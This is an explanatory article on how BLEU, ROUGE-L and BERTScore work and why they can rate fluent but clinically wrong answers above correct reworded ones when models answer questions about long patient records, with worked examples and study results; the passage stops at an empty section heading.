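# Why n-gram and embedding similarity scores mislead when judging language-model answers about long clinical records

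## How do BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore score an answer about a patient's record?

BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore are automatic scores for machine-written text. Each one compares the text with a version that a person wrote or approved, and returns a number, usually between 0 and 1, for how similar the two are. Researchers designed them for translations, summaries and image captions, and now also use them to score large language models' answers to questions about a patient's medical record.

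A *longitudinal record* is all of one patient's notes and results over time, often across many hospital admissions. Somebody asks a question about it, such as when the last scan took place or why a prescription changed. A clinician writes a *reference answer*, or checks one that a model drafted. The model under test reads the record, or as much of it as fits in its input, and writes a *candidate answer*. The score measures how similar the candidate is to the reference.

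*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) calls this task "clinical contextual question answering". The paper explains that hospitals want it because a cancer patient's history may be spread across years of documents of different kinds, and piecing it together burdens clinicians. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, describe a growing number of institutions where clinicians can ask a model inside the record software about a particular patient. Their benchmark, BRIE, draws on the records of 68 patients at Stanford Health Care. The median patient has 400 notes, and the largest record has 9,319.

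*Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2025) includes the case of an 88-year-old woman who went to hospital after hitting her head. A relative wants to know whether the antibiotics she got there were necessary. The excerpt from her notes has eight sentences, two of them relevant. Her oxygen levels were low, so the staff took a chest x-ray, which showed a pneumonia developing; they started intravenous antibiotics and she improved. The clinician's reference answer retells this in six sentences and concludes that the antibiotics were necessary. One of the systems in the study replied that no information was available on whether they were necessary. A person can easily see which answer is better, but it is difficult to get a score that matches that judgment across several thousand answers.

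### Where the scores came from

The obvious judge of an answer is a clinician who has read the patient's record, but reading the record is the slow part. *MEDALIGN* (Fleming, Lozano et al., 2023) cites an estimate that reviewing one patient's record for one query takes thirty minutes or more, before writing an answer. Its dataset has 303 questions and instructions with clinician-written answers, so at that rate the reading alone would take about 150 hours. Nine clinicians then graded and ranked six models' responses to each one, about 1,800 responses in total.

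A new model's answers can be scored against the existing reference answers, but they need new human grades because the old grades apply only to earlier models' answers. A careful study also requires many judgements. Soni and Demner-Fushman had 28 systems answer 100 patient questions, and three medical students judged every answer on three criteria, for a total of 25,200 judgements.

People working on translation and summarisation had faced the same problem two decades earlier. *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) put the human effort for even a simple evaluation on the scale of the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a large American test of summarising systems, at over 3,000 hours. The solution was to have people write the references once and let a program compare each new output with them. *BLEU: a Method for Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Papineni, Roukos, Ward and Zhu, 2002) had shown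 how to do this for machine translation, and Lin adapted the idea to summaries. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) came later, because the older scores can't match paraphrases.

Clinical researchers adopted these scores along with the practice of comparing answers to written references. The method is convenient because a clinician writes each reference only once, and scoring another system then takes little time. Even BERTScore, which is slower than BLEU, processed about 190 pairs of sentences a second on a single graphics card of its day. Fleming and colleagues note that there is precedent for using BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore on clinical tasks, but comparatively very little work on whether the results match human judgement there.

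Researchers still use these scores for answers about patients' records. ArchEHR-QA is a shared task, a sort of open competition, in which systems answer patients' questions from their hospital notes in at most 75 words. *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) reports that the organisers score those answers with BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and three other automatic measures. *Evaluating Biomedical Reranking for LLM-Based Question Answering over Longitudinal Clinical Notes* (2026) relies mainly on an *LLM judge*, a language model prompted to grade answers, but also reports BLEU and ROUGE for the open-ended questions.

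### Likeness, correctness and completeness

A grader might want to know a candidate answer's likeness to the reference, its correctness against the record, and its completeness. Correctness means that each thing the answer states is true of this patient according to the notes, and completeness means that it contains everything the question called for. An answer can do well on any of these and badly on the others.

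Cahoon and colleagues measure recall and precision separately, using a language model to compare the reference and the candidate fact by fact. *Fact recall* is the share of the reference's facts that appear in the candidate, so it measures completeness against the reference. *Fact precision* is the share of the candidate's facts that appear in the reference. Claude Opus 4.7, given each patient's most recent notes, had a recall of 0.78 and a precision of 0.43.

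To test whether a precision of 0.43 meant that the models were making up more than half of what they wrote, Cahoon and colleagues checked the facts in the candidate answers against the patients' records, using a sample of 50 questions across models and set-ups. The records supported 99.2% of those facts. So most of the facts that were not in the reference answers were true but went beyond what the question required.

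Other studies use different grading criteria. The rubric in *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about discharge summaries, has three grades. An answer gets 0 if it gets the core clinical content wrong, contradicts the notes, or invents a diagnosis, medication or outcome that the answer depends on. It gets 1 if the core is right but it has a harmless flaw, such as a missing detail that the question asked for. It gets 2 if it includes everything the question asks for and fits the notes, however the model words it. In MEDALIGN, clinicians marked each answer correct or incorrect. An answer was incorrect if it was clinically inappropriate given the record, failed to address the instruction, or had an error whose correction would change the clinical interpretation. These criteria don't mention omissions, though a serious one could presumably count as the last kind of error.

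The LLM judge in *Evaluating Biomedical Reranking* rates what the paper calls "semantic correctness" using only the question, the reference and the candidates, without any passage from the record. According to the paper, this measures agreement with the reference.

BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore measure how similar a candidate answer is to a reference answer, without using the patient's record. Judging correctness or completeness by these scores assumes that the reference is itself correct and complete, and that an answer with similar wording also agrees with it on the facts. The first assumption is reasonable if somebody has checked the reference. For example, a language model drafted BRIE's 675 answers, and the physicians who reviewed them judged 92.0% consistent with the patient's chart and 89.8% complete; Cahoon and colleagues then filtered the set down to 508 questions. Whether similar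 wording means agreement on the facts depends on how each score compares the two texts.

### One reference and three answers

To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose we ask three systems what happened to a patient's blood thinner when she left hospital, and why. The reference answer, which the record supports, is "apixaban was stopped on discharge because of a gastrointestinal bleed". Apixaban is a blood thinner also sold under the brand name Eliquis. The three systems reply as follows.

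- **Answer A:** "warfarin was stopped on discharge because of a gastrointestinal bleed"
- **Answer B:** "GI haemorrhage led the team to discontinue Eliquis before she went home"
- **Answer C:** "apixaban was not stopped on discharge because of a gastrointestinal bleed"

Answer A names the wrong blood thinner. Answer C names the right drug but reverses the statement, so a reader would think a patient with a bleeding gut had gone home still taking it. Answer B is entirely correct. On the *EHRNote-ChatQA* rubric, A and C would score 0 and B would score 2.

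### BLEU

An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive words; "was stopped on" is a 3-gram. BLEU starts from the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. For a given length n, that share is

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g} \min\big(\text{count}_{\text{cand}}(g),\ \text{count}_{\text{ref}}(g)\big)}{\sum_{g} \text{count}_{\text{cand}}(g)}$$

Here g runs over the different n-grams in the candidate, and the two counts are how often g occurs in the candidate and in the reference. Taking the smaller count is called clipping. The reference contains "apixaban" once, so only one of the three words in the candidate "apixaban apixaban apixaban" counts as a match, and the single-word precision is 1/3. Without clipping, all three would count and the precision would be 3/3.

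All this is precision, a share of the *candidate's* words, and a candidate could game it by being very short. So there's a brevity penalty, BP. If the candidate has c words and the reference has r, then BP is 1 when c is larger than r, and otherwise

$$BP = e^{\,1 - r/c}$$

The complete score is

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n \log p_n\Big)$$

N is the longest n-gram length, and w_n is the weight on length n. The usual choice, BLEU-4, sets N = 4 and every weight to 1/4, so the exponential is the fourth root of p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄, the geometric mean of the four precisions.

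For the three answers, the counts come out like this:

| | Answer A (wrong drug) | Answer B (correct) | Answer C ("not") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the answer | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| Single words that match | 9 of 10 | 0 of 12 | 10 of 11 |
| 2-grams that match | 8 of 9 | 0 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| 3-grams that match | 7 of 8 | 0 of 10 | 6 of 9 |
| 4-grams that match | 6 of 7 | 0 of 9 | 5 of 8 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 1 | 1 |
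| **BLEU-4** | **0.88** | **0** | **0.74** |

No answer is shorter than the ten-word reference, so the brevity penalty does not apply. For A, the four precisions multiply to exactly 0.6, and the fourth root of that is 0.88. For C, they multiply to 0.303, which gives 0.74. B shares no words with the reference.

A and C each have a single word out of place, and C loses more only because of where that word is. "Warfarin" is at the start of its sentence, so it makes just one n-gram of each length fail to match. "Not" is between other words, so it affects two 2-grams, three 3-grams and three 4-grams. If an answer kept the right drug but wrote "admission" for "discharge" in the middle of the sentence, its BLEU-4 would fall to 0.66, well below the score of the answer with the wrong drug.

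Because BLEU multiplies the precisions, a short answer that shares no 4-gram with the reference has a p₄ of 0 and a total score of 0, however many single words match. This hardly mattered in the original design because BLEU adds up the matches over a whole test corpus before dividing, and some 4-grams are bound to match over hundreds of sentences. People who score one answer at a time generally use a *smoothed* variant, which replaces the zeros with small numbers. With smoothing, answer B would score slightly above 0, by an amount that depends on the method.

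Papineni and colleagues also tested BLEU as a way to score whole corpora. They compared its scores with people's ratings of Chinese-to-English translations to see whether it put the translation systems in the right order.

### ROUGE-L

ROUGE is a family of scores. ROUGE-N counts n-grams much as BLEU does but divides by the number in the reference, so it measures recall, the share of the reference that the candidate covers. ROUGE-L does away with n-grams and looks for the *longest common subsequence*: the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Write LCS for the number of words in that list, m for the length of the reference and n for the length of the candidate. Then

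$$R = \frac{LCS}{m} \qquad P = \frac{LCS}{n} \qquad F = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,R\,P}{R + \beta^2 P}$$

R is recall, P is precision, and F combines the two. The weight on recall is set by β. When β = 1, recall and precision count equally and F is their harmonic mean.

Lin illustrates ROUGE-L with the reference "police killed the gunman". The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one 2-gram with it, "the gunman", so a count of 2-grams rates them the same, although the second reverses who killed whom. ROUGE-L, which Lin wanted to catch this kind of difference, gives the first 0.75 and the second 0.5. As a weakness, Lin points out that "the gunman police killed" also gets 0.5, because ROUGE-L counts only one of the sequences it shares with the reference, either "the gunman" or "police killed".

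Nine of the ten words in Answer A appear in the same order in the ten-word reference, so its precision and recall are both 9/10 and its ROUGE-L is 0.90. Answer C contains all ten reference words in order plus one more, so its recall is 10/10, its precision is 10/11, and its ROUGE-L is 0.95. Answer B scores 0 again.

ROUGE-L reverses BLEU's order by putting C ahead of A, and neither order has any clinical meaning. In the DUC evaluations, Lin set β very large, which makes ROUGE-L equal to recall alone. With that setting, answer C would score a perfect 1.00 because it contains every word of the reference in order. A results table may use "ROUGE-L" for either version. Scoring texts of several sentences requires another choice. Lin compares each reference sentence with every candidate sentence and pools the words that match. If one candidate sentence matches the first two words of a five-word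 reference sentence, and another matches the first, third and fifth, then four of the five words count as matched.

BLEU and ROUGE-L treat length differently. The candidate "apixaban was stopped on discharge" is true but leaves out the bleed. Every n-gram in it matches, so BLEU's precisions are all 1, and only the brevity penalty (e to the power −1) lowers the score, to 0.37. ROUGE-L has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, which gives a score of 0.67. Whether the answer is incomplete depends on whether anyone asked for the reason, and neither formula takes the question as an input.

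Much the same happens with real answers. *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) includes a question about why doctors withheld Coumadin, a brand of warfarin, after a procedure on a patient's kidney drain. The reference answer is "Risk of bleeding from the tube site." A model given the full history wrote that "Coumadin was held to prevent bleeding at the nephrostomy tube site." Ignoring capitals and full stops, the longest common subsequence is "bleeding the tube site", which is four of the reference's seven words and four of the answer's eleven, so ROUGE-L is 0.44. No 3-gram matches, so BLEU-4 without smoothing is 0.

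Given a different selection of the same history, the model answered, "Coumadin was held due to the risk of bleeding from the nephrostomy tube." A clinician would learn the same thing from both answers, but this one happens to share the reference's phrasing and scores 0.60 on ROUGE-L and 0.30 on BLEU-4.

Lin validated ROUGE on news summaries that human judges had scored for content at DUC, by measuring how well the systems' average ROUGE scores correlated with their average human scores, where 1 is perfect correlation. For hundred-word summaries of a single document, ROUGE-L's correlation was between 0.83 and 0.86 on the 2001 data and 0.99 on the 2002 data. For hundred-word summaries of several documents, it was between 0.49 and 0.65 across three years of data. Lin warned that the multi-document samples were small and left that case as an open research problem. An answer that draws on notes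 from several admissions looks more like a multi-document summary than a single-document one.

### BERTScore

Zhang and colleagues open with an example similar to answer B. The reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU gives a higher score to "people like visiting places abroad" than to "consumers prefer imported cars", because the sentence about travel shares more words with the reference. BERTScore addresses this by measuring how similar two words are instead of checking whether they are identical.

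It gets the similarities from a language model such as BERT, released by Google in 2018. The model cuts a text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words; a word it doesn't know, as many drug names would be, becomes several pieces. For each token it then produces an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that reflects how the token is used. These embeddings are contextual, which means the same word gets different numbers in different sentences. The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

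$$\cos(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{y}) = \frac{\mathbf{x} \cdot \mathbf{y}}{\|\mathbf{x}\|\,\|\mathbf{y}\|}$$

where **x** and **y** are the two embeddings, the dot stands for multiplying them number by number and adding up, and the double bars stand for a vector's length. The cosine is 1 for embeddings that point the same way and can in principle go down to −1.

Next comes the matching. Each token in the reference pairs up with whichever candidate token is most similar to it, and the average of those best similarities is the recall. Each token in the candidate pairs up with its most similar reference token, and the average of those is the precision:

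$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{j}\, s_{ij} \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_{i}\, s_{ij} \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here m is the number of tokens in the reference, n is the number in the candidate, and s with the subscripts i and j is the cosine similarity between the reference's i-th token and the candidate's j-th. The matching is *greedy*, meaning each token is matched to the most similar token in the other text, and two tokens may have the same match.

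A small table shows this step for the reference "apixaban was stopped" and the candidate "Eliquis discontinued", treating each word as a single token. The similarities are illustrative and don't come from any model.

| Illustrative similarities | Eliquis | discontinued | Best match in the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| apixaban | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| was | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| stopped | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
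| **Best match in the column** | 0.80 | 0.85 | |

Recall is the average of the best matches in the rows, (0.80 + 0.50 + 0.85) / 3 = 0.72. Precision is the average of the best matches in the columns, (0.80 + 0.85) / 2 = 0.83. F is 0.77. BLEU and ROUGE-L would both give this pair 0, so BERTScore works as intended here. But "Eliquis" counts as a match for "apixaban" because 0.80 is the highest number in its row, and no step in the calculation checks that the two words refer to the same drug.

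The word "was" lowers the recall although it hardly matters to the answer. An optional refinement deals with this by weighting each token by its rarity. The weight is the *inverse document frequency* (idf), which is minus the logarithm of the share of reference texts that contain the token. Suppose that of 100 references, 90 contain "was", 10 contain "stopped" and 2 contain "apixaban". The weights are then about 0.1, 2.3 and 3.9, using natural logarithms and leaving out a small correction for unseen tokens. The weighted recall is 0.81 instead of 0.72, and most of it comes from the drug name. Zhang and colleagues found that the weighting sometimes helped a little on translations, and they left it out of most of their experiments. It gave a significant gain on image captions.

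One more adjustment affects how the numbers look. In practice cosine similarities between embeddings occupy only part of the range, so even two unrelated sentences can get a fairly high BERTScore. Zhang and colleagues measured this *score floor*, b, by scoring a million random pairs of sentences for each language and embedding model. They then stretch the scale so that the floor lands on 0:

$$\hat{R} = \frac{R - b}{1 - b}$$

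The same formula applies to P and F. If the floor were 0.80, a raw score of 0.92 would become 0.60. Rescaling doesn't change how the systems rank, and its only purpose is to make the scores easier to read.

Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on the output of 363 translation and captioning systems. For German-to-English translations in the 2018 round of a yearly translation competition, its correlation with human judgements of whole systems was 0.999, against 0.971 for BLEU. Both did far worse on single sentences, with rank correlations of 0.55 for BERTScore and 0.415 for BLEU, though these aren't directly comparable with the figures for systems. BERTScore was clearly better than BLEU at judging single sentences, but still far from matching human judgements.

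In the captioning results, BLEU and ROUGE-L had almost no correlation with human judgement (−0.02 and 0.09). BERTScore's recall correlated at 0.89, but its F score, the version most people report, correlated at only 0.32. Zhang and colleagues recommend F for translation and advise users to consider the domain and language when choosing a configuration. They did not test BERTScore on medical records.

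### The numbers in use

With this many options, the name of a score doesn't determine its value. *AgentsEval* (Fu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to evaluate medical imaging reports, gives a formula for BERTScore that includes only precision. Its scores for two sets of rewritten reports are all between 89 and 98 out of 100, although some of the rewrites contradict most of the original findings. Akinrele and colleagues report F from a large model called RoBERTa, without rescaling, and use it only to supplement an LLM judge.

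*QU-NLP at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) reports all three scores for the same answers. The developers trained a small open model on 30,000 clinical question-and-answer samples, then on the shared task's 20 development cases to teach it the expected style of answer. On the official test, its answers scored 9.42 for BLEU, 27.04 for ROUGE-L and 43.00 for BERTScore, out of 100. These scores don't show that the answers were 9% or 43% right, or that they were better in meaning than in wording. BLEU is low mainly because it depends on four-word runs that match the reference answer, and free-text answers seldom contain many. The system's overall score, 32.87, is the unweighted average of these three scores and the three other measures, so a point of BLEU counts as much as a point of BERTScore.

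## Why can a fluent wrong answer outscore a correct one?

BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore all combine many small comparisons across the whole text, without accounting for how much each word matters to the patient. One serious error therefore lowers the score a little, while harmless rewording throughout lowers it a lot. As a result, a wrong answer that differs from the reference by one word can outscore a correct answer that shares no words with it.

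### Equal weight for every word

BLEU and ROUGE-L count a drug name or "not" as one word, the same as "the". Answer A therefore scored 0.90 on ROUGE-L despite naming the wrong blood thinner, and answer C scored 0.95 despite the added "not".

A wrong measurement can also lower the score by no more than a harmless change of wording does. *ReEvalMed* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to score chest x-ray reports, takes the phrase "irregularly marginated 3-cm mass in the lingula" (part of the left lung) and changes "3-cm" to "8-cm". Six of the seven words still match in order, so ROUGE-L is 0.86. The score would be the same if the size were right and the report said "a lingula" instead of "the lingula".

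One wrong word lowers a similarity score less in a longer answer, although a wrong drug name is just as serious for the patient. If every other word matches the reference, one wrong word gives a ROUGE-L of 0.90 in a 10-word answer and 0.99 in a 75-word answer, the longest that ArchEHR-QA allows. BLEU-4 for the 75-word answer would be about 0.97, even with the error in the middle, where it affects the most n-grams.

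N-gram scores are also weak at detecting reversed cause and effect, and many questions about a record ask why something happened. Zhang and colleagues point out that BLEU falls only mildly when "A because B" becomes "B because A", especially if A and B are long phrases, because most of the n-grams lie inside the phrases and survive the swap. If the reference is "she fell because she had a bleed in the brain" and the candidate is "she had a bleed in the brain because she fell", the candidate reverses cause and effect but still scores 0.75 on BLEU-4 and 0.70 on ROUGE-L.

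### Correct answers in other words

Answer B scored 0 because it used "Eliquis" for "apixaban" and "GI haemorrhage" for "gastrointestinal bleed". Clinical language has many such pairs. *StethoLM* (2026), which presents a model that answers questions about recordings of heart and lung sounds, gives the example of "basilar crepitations" and "crackles at the lung bases". These mean the same thing but share no words, so BLEU and ROUGE-L are both 0.

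A harmless rewrite can score low even when it keeps a few of the original words. In one example from Li and colleagues, "New left retrocardiac opacity" becomes "New opacity behind the heart on the left side". ROUGE-L is 0.31 for this pair, compared with 0.86 for the wrong tumour size.

METEOR, another similarity score that clinical papers often report, is a partial remedy. Words without an exact match can be matched by stem, as with "running" and "run", and then through stored lists of synonyms and paraphrases. The lists help only if they contain the pair in question, and they don't help much with differences in length. AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering*, examined cases where their scores disagreed. In one, a model correctly answered "diffuse ischemic bowel" (a bowel with too little blood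 supply throughout), but its METEOR score was low because the reference was a long narrative.

BERTScore handles synonyms better than n-gram scores do, though how much better is unclear. *StethoLM* uses the crepitations example to argue both that BERTScore captures equivalent meanings better and that it can still penalise a valid answer for using a synonym. Both can be true because BERTScore gives a synonym partial credit.

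### Similar embeddings for different facts

Embedding scores give wrong words partial credit too. BERT learned its embeddings largely by predicting hidden words from the words around them. In "she takes ___ for her irregular heartbeat", apixaban and warfarin both fit, so training tends to give them similar embeddings. The same goes for "left" and "right", "improved" and "worsened", or 5 mg and 50 mg. Similar embeddings show that two words occur in similar contexts, which is true of opposites and rival drugs as well as synonyms.

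*MedCAT* (2019) gives a small example from a tool that finds medical concepts in notes. The tool learned embeddings from about 2.4 million notes in MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. The medications most similar to "hypertensive disease" included metoprolol 50 mg and metoprolol 25 mg, and those most similar to "fever" included levofloxacin and vancomycin, two different antibiotics. These embeddings are simpler than BERTScore's because each concept has the same embedding in every sentence, but they are learned from context in much the same way.

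*This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes an earlier experiment that tested negation more directly. Leung and colleagues ran BERTScore on 20 equivalent and negated sentence pairs and found that the negated ones still got high similarity scores.

In *Beyond Fluency*, Palau, Vogt and colleagues (2026) altered reference reports of lower-spine MRI scans in controlled ways and measured how much the scores fell. Reversing a negation and replacing words with synonyms each lowered BERTScore by 6.6%. Naming the wrong level of the spine lowered it by 5.3%. Superficial structural changes, such as adding a standard header, lowered it by 11.5%, more than any of the clinical errors did.

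They also swapped medical terms, which lowered the score by 5.5%, but this figure is harder to interpret because one of the supposed errors replaces "stenosis" with "narrowing", which means the same thing.

The best measurements of how similarity scores handle numbers come from finance. In *FinNuE*, Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that BERTScore gives 0.97 to a pair of sentences when revenue rises by 2% in one and 20% in the other. It also scored 4% against 40% higher (0.976) than 3.56% against 4% (0.964). They attribute this to how BERTScore splits and matches text. It splits "3.56" into three tokens, "3", "." and "56", none of which represents the quantity, whereas "4" and "40" are single tokens that are easily matched.

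Numbers have some effect on the score. When Huang and colleagues varied a number at random within one sentence, BERTScore rated the closest value above the most distant one 92% of the time. With more systematic changes, such as moving a decimal place or shifting a date, this fell to 83%. When they compared changes of that kind across two different sentences, BERTScore scored the smaller change higher only 48% of the time, which is about chance. A version of BERT with further training on financial documents did no better. Huang and colleagues expect the same weakness in medical records, which seems likely because BERTScore processes a dose of 2.5 mg the same way as a revenue figure.

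Because BERTScore averages over tokens, each of these near-matches lowers the score only slightly. If a ten-token answer names the wrong drug, the two drugs have a similarity of 0.85, and the other nine tokens match at 1, the answer scores 0.985. A correct answer that rewords all ten tokens, each with a match at 0.85, scores 0.85, so it loses ten times as much as the wrong one. With real embeddings, changing one word also slightly shifts the embeddings of its neighbours, but the loss still depends on how many tokens differ.

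Adding "not" lowers the score only slightly, for a related reason. In answer C, every word of the reference still has a near-identical match, so recall hardly changes. Precision falls a little, because "not" is only one of about eleven tokens.

Weighting tokens by rarity would increase the penalty for a swapped drug name, but it would reduce the penalty for a reversed statement, because "no" and "not" are common in clinical notes.

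### The score floor

Two answers to the same clinical question usually share a topic, a sentence pattern and some stock phrases. These similarities alone produce a fairly high BERTScore, even for an uninformative answer.

In the spine study by Palau and colleagues, several models wrote a report from an MRI scan, and most of the average BERTScores were between 87 and 92 out of 100. One model, MAIRA-2, was designed for chest x-rays. Its sample report starts with clear lungs and a heart of normal size, then describes a collapsed vertebra that the reference doesn't mention. MAIRA-2 averaged 89.7, only 1.9 points below the best model, MedGemma-27B, which averaged 91.6.

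Even the best model did little better than guessing in a separate test of which discs had which problem. The models' balanced accuracy ranged from 50 to 57%, and guessing would give 50%.

A high score can also reflect an easy task. Alshamlan (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, reports a BERTScore of 0.951 for short written impressions of brain scans but argues against taking it seriously. The small model, trained on 487 cases, outscored a larger one trained on 21,152 hospital reports, for which other researchers had reported 0.805. Alshamlan considers it more likely that the score was high because both the inputs and the references followed templates, and BERTScore is known to saturate on such text. Without a comparison, such as the score of an untrained model or a fixed template, the result can't show that the impressions were good.

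AlMannaa and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind on patients' records, asking models the same questions with all of the patient's notes and with none. EHRNoteQA has 962 clinician-refined questions about discharge summaries, and EHR-DS-QA has 478 questions with physician-verified answers. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model.

| Questions | Notes given | Judged correctness (%) | BERTScore F1 |
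|---|---|---|---|
| EHRNoteQA | none | 0.71 | 66.56 |
| EHRNoteQA | all | 67.88 | 81.50 |
| EHR-DS-QA | none | 20.16 | 72.67 |
| EHR-DS-QA | all | 57.21 | 79.59 |

On EHRNoteQA, a model with no information about the patient got almost nothing right but still had a BERTScore of 66.56. Reading the notes raised judged correctness by 67 points and BERTScore by 15. On EHR-DS-QA, it raised correctness by 37 points and BERTScore by only 7.

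An LLM judge graded each answer's correctness from 1 to 5 against the reference, and AlMannaa and colleagues converted the grades to a scale from 0 to 100 before averaging them. An average of 0.71% therefore means that nearly every answer got the lowest grade, which the judge's instructions reserve for answers that make no correct claims or completely fail to answer the question. The judge was built on the same Qwen model that wrote the answers, so it may have graded them leniently. That could raise the correctness figures, but it can hardly explain the difference between answers written with notes and answers written without them.

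BERTScore used embeddings from Clinical BioBERT, a version of BERT further trained on biomedical and clinical text, so its scores still have a floor even with clinical embeddings.

The same paper's tables of bootstrap tests, which check the results by resampling the questions, have somewhat different averages, but the contrast is just as clear. Without notes, the figures are close to those above. With all notes, judged correctness is nine or ten points higher, at 77.01% and 66.78%, and BERTScore is one or two points higher.

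The floor only applies when the model returns something that reads like an answer, though. On two other sets of questions, where the model had to copy a phrase from the notes, Qwen2.5-32B without notes had BERTScores of only 10.35 and 2.16. A smaller version of the same model scored 70.73 and 74.06. An average as low as 2 is hard to get with real sentences, so the larger model presumably often returned nothing at all.

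Vague answers can also score well. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Sakib, Chisty and Zhang (2026) point out that "medication" is close in meaning to "acetaminophen 500 mg every 6 hours" but useless as an instruction. In their test of three models on public-health questions, the answers averaged 51.6% for sentence-embedding similarity to the reference but 6.2% for naming the same medical terms. Some of that gap comes from their method, which didn't count "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as a match and found only 61% of the key terms in a sample that people had checked.

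Baseline rescaling, which moves the floor to 0, solves only part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues measured the floor on random pairs of web sentences, which have very little in common. A wrong answer about a patient shares much more with the reference, so it will usually score well above that floor.

One could use the no-notes scores as a local floor instead. With the same formula, the 81.50 on EHRNoteQA becomes 45 and the 79.59 on EHR-DS-QA becomes 25, so two scores that looked almost equal are now 20 points apart because the two sets of questions have different floors. The rescaled scores are more informative, but they still don't estimate how many answers are right. Some of the no-notes answers on EHR-DS-QA were also partly correct, so their score of 72.67 isn't purely a floor.

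Rescaling keeps the scores in the same order, so a wrong answer that outscores a correct one still does, by a larger margin.

### Harmful errors and harmless rewording

A good score should fall when an answer contains a dangerous error and stay the same when only the wording changes. Li and colleagues tested these two properties separately. They had a language model rewrite chest x-ray reports, changing one aspect at a time, such as location, size or negation. Clinicians checked the resulting 400 pairs. Half of the rewrites contain a clinically significant error, and the other half differ from the original in ways that don't matter clinically.

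A good metric should have a low *discriminative score*, its average on the pairs with a significant error, and a high *robustness score*, its average on the harmless pairs. The last two columns of the table cover only the negation pairs. In one with a significant error, "No evidence of pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) becomes "Pneumothorax is present". In a harmless one, "No pleural effusion is seen" becomes "There is no definite pleural effusion".

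| | Significant errors, all | Harmless changes, all | Significant errors, negation | Harmless changes, negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 78.48 | 41.89 | 82.99 | 24.90 |
| ROUGE-L | 87.90 | 65.95 | 88.67 | 46.60 |
| METEOR | 89.40 | 70.20 | 90.59 | 49.20 |
| BERTScore | 97.31 | 92.99 | 97.72 | 88.91 |

All four scores are higher for the reports with significant errors. BLEU has the largest gap, at 37 points, and METEOR's synonym lists reduce it to 19. BERTScore's gap is only four points, but its scores fall in a narrow range. If its floor were 80, rescaling to 0–100 would turn 97.31 and 92.99 into 87 and 65, and the gap would grow to 22 points.

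The test's design explains some of this. Li and colleagues kept plenty of unchanged text around the significant errors, so that the error would be the main difference. They deliberately cut the unchanged text around the harmless changes, so that a score couldn't be high just because the rest of the report matched. One changed word lowers the score far more in a short fragment than in a full report, so the two columns aren't directly comparable, and the gaps between them don't predict how often a wrong answer will outscore a correct one in practice. They do show that the amount of matching text can affect a score more than a reversed diagnosis does.

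A smaller test in the same study gave a similar result. Li and colleagues rewrote four reports at five levels of severity, from changes of style to outright contradictions, to see whether the scores fell at each step. The scores fell when one significant error became several, but every score rose between the minor factual slips and the single significant error, and again between the multiple errors and the contradictions. The contradictions were made with small insertions that left most of the report intact. Four reports are too few for precise figures, but the pattern is consistent with how the scores are calculated, because they followed the amount of text changed.

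### Similarity and correctness on average

Similarity scores still rise with correctness. In the comparison by AlMannaa and colleagues, all four models had a higher BERTScore with the notes than without them on every set of questions. If two systems differ by a large amount on the same questions, such as 15 points, the higher-scoring one is probably giving better answers.

Most comparisons involve much smaller differences, and a given difference in BERTScore does not correspond to a fixed difference in correctness. When models were given all the notes instead of none, a one-point rise in BERTScore corresponded to a rise of about 4.5 points in judged correctness on EHRNoteQA and about 5.4 on EHR-DS-QA. When two models both had the notes, the one with the higher BERTScore could be judged correct less often. On EHRNoteQA, QwQ-32B, a model that reasons at length before answering, had a judged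 correctness of 75.52%, compared with 67.88% for Qwen2.5-32B, but its BERTScore was slightly lower (81.02 against 81.50).

The bootstrap tests confirmed that QwQ-32B was significantly better on correctness, but its BERTScore was no higher than the other model's in 99.8% of the resamples. AlMannaa and colleagues suggest that it added details that were compatible with the reference but not in it. The judge's instructions allowed these additions, but BERTScore fell because the extra words had no good match in the reference.

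Averaging also obscures whether answers differ from the reference in fact or only in wording. Suppose two systems each answer 100 questions, using ten tokens per answer, with the same similarities as in the drug example. The first names the wrong drug in ten answers and loses 0.015 on each. The second gets all 100 right but completely rewords one answer and loses 0.15 on it. If all their other answers match the reference exactly, both systems have an average BERTScore of 0.9985.

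## What changes when the record is long?

In a long record, the same drugs, diagnoses and tests recur from one admission to the next, so a model has more chances to describe the wrong admission in nearly the same words as the right answer. The reference answer also covers a smaller share of what is true of the patient, so a low score is harder to interpret.

Most of the evidence comes from models that are small or old by late-2026 standards. It is useful for judging the scores but a poor guide to how well current models answer.

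### Answers from the wrong admission

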